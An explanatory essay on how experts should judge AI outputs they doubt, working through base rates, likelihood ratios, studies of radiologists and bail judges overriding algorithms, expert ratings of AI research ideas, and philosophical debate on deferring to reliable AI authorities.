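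Ioannidis extended the formula to cover bias, by which he meant anything that turns a negative result into a reported finding. Fluent writing could have a similar effect on an expert. If it leads the expert to accept a tenth of the outputs they would otherwise have doubted, correct or not, the share of accepted outputs that are correct falls from 24% to 15%. He also considered many teams testing the same hypothesis. Similarly, if ten such experts judge each output independently and one approval is enough to accept it, only about 7% of accepted outputs are correct, hardly better than the base rate.

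Ioannidis's conclusion that most findings are false is harder to transfer to AI outputs, because it depends on the values he assumed for *R*. According to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, critics have called the model's assumptions pessimistic. Research on AI outputs need not assume such values, since tests can measure how often a system is right.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) makes another criticism, that the proof is partly circular because the model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis answered in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007) that the equations work with any significance level and that the findings in his own examples had anywhere from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true. The 1,000-output example has a similar limitation. It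 sorts outputs only into doubted and not doubted, so a vague unease counts as much as a suspicion the expert can almost prove. The 2.3% is right for somebody who knows only that the expert was doubtful, but an expert who knows the reason for the doubt can often make a better estimate.

### Sound verdicts, costly policy

By these figures, rejection is the better policy whenever the base rate is low. But it discards 40% of the correct outputs at every base rate (20 of 50, 200 of 500 and 360 of 900), because that share depends only on how often the expert doubts correct work. A low base rate makes each rejection more likely to be right, but it doesn't help the expert recognize the outputs that are correct.

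Each of the 875 rejections at the 5% base rate is reasonable, since each has only a 2.3% chance of being a mistake, but the expert can still predict that about 20 of them will be mistakes. Judging the policy of rejection therefore requires more than the probability that each output is correct. It also depends on what the 20 lost outputs were worth and whether there was a practical way to find them.

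An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a security guard who keeps finding that noises outside are just the wind. He stops looking and assumes that every noise is the wind, which is right 99.9% of the time. But the building's owners hired him to catch the other 0.1%, so he is now no more useful to them than a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

At a base rate of 5%, a reviewer who rejects all 1,000 outputs judges 950 of them correctly. The expert, who accepts whatever seems plausible, judges only 885 correctly but finds 30 of the 50 correct outputs, all of which the first reviewer misses. A high rate of correct verdicts therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is contributing anything, since it may only mean that most of the outputs were wrong.

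The essay also warns about false consensus. Suppose three experts reject an output. If each read it independently and doubted it for separate reasons, and each judgment has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, the odds that the output is wrong rise from 19:1 to more than 200:1. If all three merely remembered that AI outputs are usually wrong, the odds stay at 19:1, because the prior already includes that fact.

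Because people had so often lied about religious miracles, Hume recommended a general resolution "never to lend any attention" to such reports. That resolution loses nothing if, as Hume believed, no such report has ever been true. Anyone who adopts it toward AI outputs when 5% of them are correct rejects 50 correct outputs in every thousand, and has no way to notice if the rate rises to 50%.

### Losses among the best outputs

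Opponents of rejection argue that correct outputs look stranger the further they go beyond what experts know. If they are right, rejecting strange outputs will discard most of the best ones.

Suppose an expert reviews 100 correct outputs, of which 80 are about as good as the expert's own work and 20 go beyond it. If the expert accepts 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, the expert rejects 4 from the first and 14 from the second. The overall false-rejection rate is only 18%, but most of the rejected outputs are from the more advanced group. If each output in that group is worth ten times as much as one in the first, the expert has rejected just over half of the total value.

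The policy also makes its losses hard to see. Only 6 of the 82 accepted outputs go beyond expert knowledge, so the system appears to exceed it about 7% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. The loss grows as systems advance. If 80 of the 100 correct outputs went beyond expert work, the same expert would reject 57 of the 100 instead of 18. The fixed 40% in the earlier example was a simplification, and it is probably too generous to experts when systems are overtaking them.

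Games provide some clear cases of better work looking stranger. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes strategies that surprised expert players and worked, including Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, the unusually large bets of the poker program Libratus, and a plan in the board game Diplomacy that involved abandoning one's home territory entirely. But people remember these moves because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a comparable list of strange moves that were bad.

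Studies of human research are more systematic, but they conflict. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers at an American medical school each score 15 randomly assigned grant proposals from a pool of 150. Moderate novelty raised scores, but the most novel proposals scored worse. Evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialty, perhaps because they could see more of the problems. The lower scores for the most novel proposals are what one would expect if false rejections concentrate among the best work, but also if very novel proposals tend to be worse, which Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out. A proposer's standing may also matter. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes evidence that novelty was associated with success in competitive funding only for high-status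 scientists, and with failure for low-status ones.

Journals showed the opposite preference. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. The most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, which averaged 32%. One explanation the paper discusses is that a finished manuscript can persuade skeptics with results that a proposal doesn't yet have. If so, experts should be fairer to a complete AI proof than to an AI-generated hypothesis. However, the study measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list, and a manuscript can have those without looking wrong. Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional had an even larger advantage, 19.9 points. Submission 5A had a roughly similar mixture of the unusual and the conventional.

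Rejection also seems to sort papers reasonably well on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. That average is compatible with a few terrible mistakes. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces of physics, for being "too removed from reality".

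The concentration argument is plausible, then, for outputs that experts judge by appearance. It is weaker where a reader can follow all the reasoning or test the answer directly, as with the counterexamples to Problem 7. It also doesn't support the idea that strange outputs are probably brilliant. At the 5% base rate, if 10 of the 50 correct outputs go beyond expert work and the expert accepts 30% of those and 95% of the ordinary correct ones, the expert rejects 7 of the 10, along with 2 ordinary correct outputs and 855 wrong ones. The expert therefore rejects most of the best outputs, but they make up less than 1% of all rejections.

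### Doubt as a reason to check

Doubt can be a reason for an expert to examine an output more closely, though both sides have so far assumed that the expert must reject it. As Deming notes, Sagan wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued", and he required strong evidence from those who wanted others to believe the result.

In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues (2021) debated where the maxim should apply, after reading reports that honeybees can do arithmetic. Richard Shiffrin applied it to final acceptance but was lenient about first publication, because he would tolerate many false leads for a few important discoveries. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied that false claims pollute the literature and are nearly impossible to remove. He cited a project that repeated 31 studies from a leading psychology journal. Thirty of the original studies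 had reported significant results, but only 6 of the repeats did.

Wagenmakers's worry is a good reason not to publish or act on unchecked outputs, but it isn't a reason to discard them. In the first run of the 1,000-output example, an expert would have to examine about 44 doubted outputs to find one that is correct. At a base rate of 50%, the number is just over 3. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much effort each check takes and how valuable a correct output is.

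Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* that repeated checks can also make very unlikely claims credible. In Ioannidis's gene search, each positive study multiplies the odds in favor of a link by 12. One study leaves the probability at 0.12%, but three independent positive studies raise it to about 15%, and a fourth to about 67%. False claims rarely survive repeated study. Of 166 gene associations that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. The calculation requires the studies to be independent, so asking a model to approve its own proof four times would not have the same effect.

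The practical objection is that nobody has time to check everything. Journal editors already face this problem and reject many manuscripts without sending them to referees. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* acknowledges that this saves reviewing time, but reports that editors of the same journal agree only modestly about which papers to turn away. An expert with too many AI outputs may likewise have to set some aside unchecked. It would be more accurate to record those as unexamined than as wrong, since the expert has only the base rate and a first impression to go on, and somebody with more time or an easier way to check may want to look at them later.

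## How well experts tell right from wrong when they disagree with an AI system

The worked examples so far used assumed rates at which experts doubt wrong and correct outputs. Researchers can measure these rates when a person and an AI system answer the same question and somebody else establishes the right answer. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, courts and business, and much of it concerns yes-or-no questions, for which the arithmetic is simple.

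### When two verdicts conflict

Suppose an expert answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, and an AI system does so with probability *b*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the questions that defeat the expert are no harder than usual for the system. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The system is right and the expert wrong with probability *b*(1 − *a*), and the opposite happens with probability *a*(1 − *b*). The chance that the system is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

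*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| System's accuracy | How often they disagree | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 21% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 97% | 12% | 78% |

An expert who works with the 70% system is right in about four out of five disputes and could reasonably come to expect that. If the system improves to 97%, the same expert is wrong in nearly four out of five. Disputes also become rarer, so the expert has fewer chances to notice the change.

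By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is right start at *b* to 1 − *b*, and the expert's contrary verdict divides them by *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 9 for an expert who is right 90% of the time. The 97% system's odds start at about 32 to 1 and fall to about 3.6 to 1. A system that offers a proof always implies that the proof is correct, so for proofs *b* is the base rate of correct proofs.

A likelihood ratio of 9 is too high, however, because disputes tend to arise over hard questions. An expert who is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on those, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. The system is probably less accurate on hard questions too, so the expert's accuracy and the system's should be measured on questions of similar difficulty.

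### Shared errors and questions with many answers

Errors are rarely independent. A blurred X-ray, for example, is hard for everyone to read. If the 90% expert and the 97% system are both wrong on 2% of questions, instead of the 0.3% that independence would give, then only the expert is wrong on 8% and only the system on 1%. The system is therefore right in 8 of 9 disputes, or 89%. With the 70% system, shared errors make the expert more likely to be right in a dispute. If both are wrong on 8% of questions instead of 3%, the system is right in only 2 of 24 disputes.

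Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for the more accurate party when the two disagree, and they make agreement less reassuring. In the example, when the 90% accurate expert and the 97% accurate system agree, shared errors raise the chance that both are wrong from 0.3% to about 2%.

When a physician chooses among hundreds of diagnoses, the physician and the AI system can disagree and both be wrong, which can't happen on a yes-or-no question. If the physician is right 60% of the time and the system 70%, the formula for yes-or-no questions gives the system a 61% chance of being right when they disagree. With so many possible wrong answers that the two almost never pick the same one, the system is right in 48% of disagreements, the physician in 31% and neither in 21%. The system's answer is still more likely to be right than the physician's, but it is wrong more often than not. Agreement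 is much stronger evidence than on a yes-or-no question, as long as the errors are independent, because two parties would seldom arrive at the same wrong diagnosis by chance.

### Forty-one thousand decisions

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgments with and without AI advice. The 1,229 participants included dermatologists looking at skin lesions and doctors examining colonoscopies, but also people trying to spot deepfakes or fake hotel reviews. The AI systems were right 77% of the time overall. They disagreed with the person's own judgment in about a third of cases, and they were right in about 62% of those disagreements (21% of all cases, compared with 13% in which the person was right).

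These figures imply that people were right about 69% of the time on their own. Given that accuracy and the AI systems' accuracy, the formula predicts that the AI systems would be right in 60% of disagreements. The figures also imply that the person and the AI system were both wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent.

People who saw that the AI system disagreed with them could change their minds. They rejected its advice in 66% of the cases in which it was right and 80% of the cases in which it was wrong, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice (the likelihood ratio). Out of every 1,000 cases, they rejected correct advice about 139 times and wrong advice about 104 times, so most of their rejections were mistakes.

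People's own first judgments conflicted with 57% of the AI systems' wrong answers and 27% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Nearly all the information in a rejection therefore came from this independent judgment, and the decision to stand by it added very little. In one study of expert dermatologists, advice with explanations led to no better results than advice alone. Berger and colleagues prefer to keep human and AI judgments separate and let a second person break ties.

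Many of these participants had no special training, and a specialist refereeing a proof in their own field may do much better. But an experiment with radiologists shows that professional training does not guarantee good use of AI advice.

### The radiologist experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare a radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without AI.

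The AI system had learned from more than 224,000 X-rays. It used only the image and gave probabilities without reasons. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgment would have scored 0.88. Yet radiologists who saw the predictions were no more accurate on average than those who did not, even though seeing them shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the system's by 18%.

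To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal user of Bayes' rule. Their model adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale, on which multiplying odds becomes addition:

log(final odds) = *w* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + *v* × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner gives both sources full weight, so *w* and *v* both equal 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists' *v* was 0.88, but their *w* was only 0.26.

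Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI system gives a prediction that is nine times as common in patients with the abnormality as in patients without it. If that prediction is independent of what the radiologist noticed, the radiologist should raise the probability to 69%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 34%, because the radiologist treats evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 as though the ratio were less than 2.

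Giving too little weight to good evidence would make AI advice less useful, but it could not make anyone less accurate. Yet the radiologists became less accurate when the AI system was uncertain, and when they themselves had been confident that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second mistake, a form of *correlation neglect*, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Here, the radiologist's and the AI system's assessments were based on the same X-ray.

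Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI system predicts 30%. Taken alone, the AI prediction looks like evidence for the abnormality, since 30% is twice the usual rate. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will therefore raise the 50% to about 56%, using the estimated weights. But the AI prediction probably reflects the same shadow and is still only 30%, which is a reason for the radiologist to go below 50%.

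In 22% of assessments, treating the AI prediction as independent evidence implied revising a judgment in the wrong direction, and radiologists did worse with AI help. In about half, treating the prediction as independent could make radiologists revise too far, and AI help did some harm. It improved the remaining quarter, and the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

*Correlation neglect* also limits how much experts gain from better AI systems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the benefit of AI advice depends on how much of the system's evidence the person already has. If the overlap is small, even people who ignore the overlap benefit. If it is moderate, a weak system makes their decisions worse because they count the shared evidence twice, and only a sufficiently capable system makes up for this. If it is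 large, they do better alone until the system is good enough to decide without them, so giving them AI advice is never the best option. A specialist and a model that learned from the same textbooks could easily share a mistaken belief, so the model's agreement that a method "never works" is weaker evidence than it seems.

Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, whereas the AI predictions did not improve their accuracy. The history can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. The AI system had no access to the patient's history, so a radiologist who disagreed because of it was using evidence that the prediction could not have taken into account.

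The experiment tested an image classifier from 2019. Current systems can read a patient's history and write out their reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. Written reasoning might help experts see which evidence they share with a system, though the dermatologists' experience with explanations is not encouraging.

### Overrides scored against outcomes

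Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real decisions by judges in a large American city about whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

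Scoring these overrides is difficult because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done after release, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. Angelova and colleagues could partly fill this gap because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges gave an indication of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate merely for being more lenient.

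On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, notes that the sample was only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people.

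The better and weaker judges had similar experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants.

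Angelova and colleagues cite two other studies that found similar problems. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees. A study of patients with an irregular heartbeat found that most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification.

However, overrides can raise profits. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes an experiment at a chain that sells spare car parts and uses an algorithm to manage its stock. Letting merchants adjust the forecasts that went into the algorithm raised profitability by 4.9% compared with full automation. This may have worked partly because the merchants corrected a particular input instead of rejecting the final answer, but the experiment did not compare the two approaches.

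Most of these algorithms were much simpler than current AI systems. The court's risk score, for instance, used facts such as prior arrests, parole status and age at first arrest, so a judge could easily know something relevant that it left out. Experts will have that advantage less often over a system that has processed the whole file.

### Doubts that have little to do with errors

Several experiments have found that people's doubts about an output depend on things other than whether it is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and asked them to revise it. When the score was too harsh, the experts corrected it less if it was labelled as AI-generated, leaving their revised marks 22% further from the fair one. When the score was too generous, the label made no detectable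 difference.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written statements were true, with help from what they believed was an AI lie detector. The more confident its prediction, the further people moved away from it, especially when the prediction was that someone was lying. These changes either reduced accuracy or made no difference to it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimated their own ability to spot lies and disliked accusing anyone. A doctor might feel a similar reluctance about an alarming diagnosis, though a lie-detection task with untrained participants is weak evidence about doctors.

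Fatigue matters too. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment on personal finance in which the AI system's advice was always appropriate. Participants who considered themselves experts still accepted less of it as the experiment went on, though the decline was smaller when the system advised on only some of the decisions. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own opinion. These participants' expertise was self-reported, but IESE, a business school, reports something similar for pricing managers at the clothing company Zara, most of whom departed from a software tool's suggestions more often when they had too many to check.

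A referee's hundredth AI proof may therefore get a harsher reading than the first, even if it is just as good.

### Judging new ideas

A harder question is whether experts can judge unconventional outputs, which are unlike anything they would have proposed. Two large studies of AI-generated research ideas suggest that experts overrate some ideas and underrate others.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the central puzzle from each of many recent preprints and had 26 language models propose hypotheses to explain it. The scientists who wrote the preprints then each rated five of these hypotheses on how novel, feasible and probable they were, and on how willing they would be to pursue them. In all, 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

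Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these hypotheses as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and how likely a hypothesis seemed affected their willingness more than twice as much as how novel it seemed. This could be good judgment, since the scientists know their subject and an idea close to one they have already investigated may well be more likely to work. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study cannot show how many good ones the scientists turned down.

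The effect of seniority is harder to defend as a judgment of quality. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue any AI hypothesis, although they rated the hypotheses as no less novel, feasible or probable. They may have had better uses for their time. Whatever the reason, a senior scientist's refusal to pursue an AI idea was weaker evidence against the idea than it might seem.

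*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research proposals about language models by having researchers carry them out. Human experts wrote some of the proposals, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the others. Reviewers had already rated the AI proposals higher. The study randomly assigned 43 proposals, 24 of them from AI, to experienced researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper on the results. A separate group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

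| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by between one and two points on every measure, while scores for the human ideas fell only on the overall rating. After the work was done, the human ideas scored higher on average, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that scores fell more for the AI ideas is statistically much stronger.

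The reviewers had rated the AI proposals too generously, and their ratings were also a poor guide to individual ideas. Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to seem somewhat less so afterward. When reviewers could see experiments, they noticed weaknesses they had missed in the proposals.

Experts should therefore be wary of both their enthusiasm for fluent AI proposals and their dislike of unfamiliar ones. Neither study supports accepting strange ideas on trust, and Si and colleagues' results suggest at least some AI ideas deserved more skepticism than they received. Newer models may produce better ideas, but nothing in the experiment suggests experts could recognize them from a written plan.

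### What makes a doubt informative

An expert's doubt is stronger evidence of an error when the expert can name a specific flaw. Suppose an expert correctly identifies a faulty step in half of wrong proofs but mistakenly sees one in 2% of correct proofs. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of 25. If half of the proofs are correct, a proof in which the expert names a flaw has a 4% chance of being correct, compared with 31% after the vaguer doubt in the previous section.

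Experts also learn something when they look for a flaw and find none. The expert in this example finds no flaw in 50% of wrong proofs and 98% of correct ones, so finding none raises the chance that a proof is correct from 50% to 66%. Someone who rejects a proof because it feels wrong, without looking for a flaw, doesn't get this evidence.

An expert's objection to an AI output is correct only if the output has the flaw the expert describes. One of Problem 5's authors had a specific objection to using Girsanov's theorem, but it did not apply to submission 5A.

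Experts also have good reason to doubt a system's answer when they have relevant information that it lacked. The radiologists benefited from clinical history, and the best judges seem to have benefited from knowing about defendants' circumstances. But the other judges had similar information and mostly made things worse with it. An expert should be able to say which fact the system lacked and why it changes the answer. In mathematics, experts have this advantage less often because everything needed to check a proof is usually on the page, though they may still know what a conjecture's author meant to ask.

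Experts need feedback to learn how reliable their doubts are, and many get little. Wolczynski and colleagues note that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI help, but those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. IESE reports that clear feedback on the revenue from managers' decisions at Zara had the greatest effect on those who had overridden the software most, and they began to follow it more often.

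Feedback on rejected outputs alone can be misleading. Suppose an expert records a verdict on 40 AI outputs before anyone checks them, and 24 turn out to be wrong. The expert doubted 18 of the 24 wrong outputs and 12 of the 16 correct ones, which is 75% of each group. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the doubts contain no information about whether an output is wrong. Although 18 of the 30 doubts (60%) were right, only a record that includes the correct outputs could show that they were uninformative.

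## Whether a better track record should outweigh the expert's own reasons

An AI system with a better record than the expert will usually be right when the two disagree. Philosophers have two main answers to what the expert should then do with their own reasons for disagreeing. *Preemptionism* holds that a more reliable authority's verdict should replace those reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. The *total-evidence view* holds that the expert should weigh the verdict as evidence alongside everything else they know.

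### The case for giving way

Preemptionism rests on the track-record argument. In the previous section's example, the expert is right 90% of the time and the system 97%, with independent errors. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an expert who always defers to the system gets 970 right. An expert who holds out in a third of the disputes, and picks them no better than at random, gets about 947 right. Holding out improves the expert's score only if the expert is right in more than half of the disputes where they hold out.

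Critics reply that an expert might manage that by disagreeing with the system only when certain. Preemptionists answer that anyone who can reliably spot the system's mistakes on some class of questions is the better authority on that class, so their argument never required such a person to defer there. This is fair, but the expert still has to recognize such questions before knowing who is right. Most judges in the bail study chose their overrides badly, though about one in ten chose well.

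A standard objection to preemptionism imagines a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Zagzebski replies that the patient can be more certain that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide, and can therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority. So even a preemptionist can let an absurd verdict count against its source. A preemptionist could have counted the false inequalities in submission 4D against the system, but one who trusted the system would have had to accept the argument in 5A, which was surprising but not absurd.

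Christoph Jäger raises a different problem in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). The person may already agree with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. For example, a mathematician might understand why a theorem is true and then learn that an AI system has also proved it. On Zagzebski's view, the mathematician should replace that understanding with the bare fact that the system accepts the theorem, which seems to leave the mathematician worse off.

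In *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), Sarah Wright doubts that Raz's argument applies to belief, arguing that epistemic and political authority differ too much. One obvious difference is that a driver can obey a speed limit while thinking it silly, but nobody can believe a theorem while thinking it false.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange grants that preemptionism looks especially attractive for AI systems, since some are very accurate in narrow domains and none gets tired. But he thinks three familiar objections to it also become stronger.

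Lange's first objection to deference is that authorities miss things. A user impressed by a system's record may assume it has already taken their reasons into account, even if it never had the information. The second is that deference can trap people in a community with bad standards. AI systems can shape what their users read without the users noticing, and they don't express the hesitation or self-doubt that might show that a human expert lacks the knowledge to judge. The third is that people who give up their own reasons need something to put in their place. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis gives up the grounds for their own opinion without gaining any for the new one.

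That last objection applies to the image classifier in the radiologist experiment, which gave only probabilities. It is much weaker against a system that writes out a proof. However, visible reasoning may make uncritical deference worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displaying a chatbot's chain of thought encourages people to see the chatbot as their intellectual superior and defer to it.

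Lange's own proposal is that users should defer by default to a system that has demonstrated its reliability, but should withhold or reconsider that deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
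- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

An unconventional output can meet any of these conditions, but its strangeness alone is weak evidence that it does. A strange answer may indicate that the question lies outside the validated domain, as a famous conjecture does for a system that has proved reliable only on short research problems. But 5A answered an ordinary research question by an unfamiliar route. Evidence of recurring error has to come from the system's record. Submission 4C met that condition because these models were known to invent citations, so a theorem that conveniently matched the problem was worth looking up. Missing evidence is common in medicine, where the system may not have the patient's history, and rarer in mathematics.

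Disagreement from a comparable authority is the awkward condition, because an unconventional output conflicts, by definition, with what a competent specialist expects. If that specialist is about as reliable as the system, every unconventional output meets the condition, and the default of deference never applies. If the specialist is clearly less reliable, their surprise doesn't count, and they need to find someone more reliable who shares it. Whether to defer therefore depends on how close "comparably reliable" has to be, which Lange doesn't specify.

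He does say that few current systems would qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. His nearest examples are narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. AI systems have improved a great deal since he wrote in 2025, but their record on unconventional outputs has hardly been measured, so his conclusion probably still holds for those outputs.

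Lange also argues that experts who always defer to the system may lose the skill they need to notice when it fails, while having to keep looking for exceptions gives them some practice. The accuracy figures don't account for this.

### Weighing verdicts by log odds

Lange calls an AI output a "contributory reason" but doesn't say how much it should contribute. For yes-or-no questions there is a precise answer. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, considered a group of judges whose errors are independent, facing two answers that are equally likely in advance. The group is right most often if it takes a weighted vote in which each judge's weight is proportional to

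ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the judge's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. This is Bayes' rule again, on the same logarithmic scale as the model of the radiologists.

In one of their examples, two of five judges are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%. If one of the best judges decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote lowers that to 87.7%, because the three weaker judges can outvote the two stronger ones. The weighted vote raises it to 92.7%, because the two best judges decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. This supports the total-evidence view, since even a 60% judge's opinion is worth having if it gets no more weight than it deserves.

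An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and a system that is right 97% of the time has a weight of 3.5, so a lone expert should defer to the system. Two independent experts who both disagree with the system have a combined weight of 4.4, so their judgment should prevail.

| Evidence against the 97% system | Weight | Chance that the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| One 90% expert | 2.2 | 78% |
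| Two 90% experts, independent | 4.4 | 29% |
| Two 90% experts who share half their verdicts | 2.7 | 68% |
| One expert with a near-conclusive objection | 6.9 | 3% |

The table's third row covers two experts who had the same teachers. In half of all cases the second automatically reaches the same verdict as the first, and in the other half the second judges independently. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions, instead of the 1% that full independence would give. Their joint objection has a weight of only 2.7, so the system's answer should again prevail. In this model, the pair lose their advantage over the system once the second expert's verdict is automatic in more than about one case in six. Colleagues from the same small field could easily agree automatically more often than that.

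Shapley and Grofman suggest treating judges who influence one another, or think alike, as a single bloc with its own accuracy. The same applies to AI systems. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system built on it both endorse a proof, their endorsements count for little more than one.

The last row concerns the expert's reason rather than their general reliability. The weight of 2.2 is an average over all the expert's objections, from vague unease to outright demonstration. Suppose that checking how an inequality scales, as the referee did with 4D, flags one wrong proof in ten but only one correct proof in 10,000. A failed scaling check then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and a weight of 6.9, which is more than enough to outweigh the system. Few objections are that strong. The named flaws in the previous section's example had a likelihood ratio of 25 and a weight of 3.2, which would still leave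 a 56% chance that this system was right.

These weights also show how the two philosophical positions differ. The lone 90% expert should side with the system under both, but an expert who lets the system's verdict replace their own reasons will be 97% confident in it, while one who counts their own doubt as evidence will be 78% confident. The second figure is correct here, because the system is wrong in 22% of these disputes. The track-record argument establishes whose answer to adopt but not how confident to be in it, which matters if the expert still has time to run a check.

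Preemptionism also gets the confidence right if the expert disputes the system's correct answers just as often as its wrong ones, because the expert's doubt then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. A casual chess player who dislikes a top engine's move is in roughly this position. For now, a referee reading a proof usually isn't, because the referee is more likely to object when the proof is wrong.

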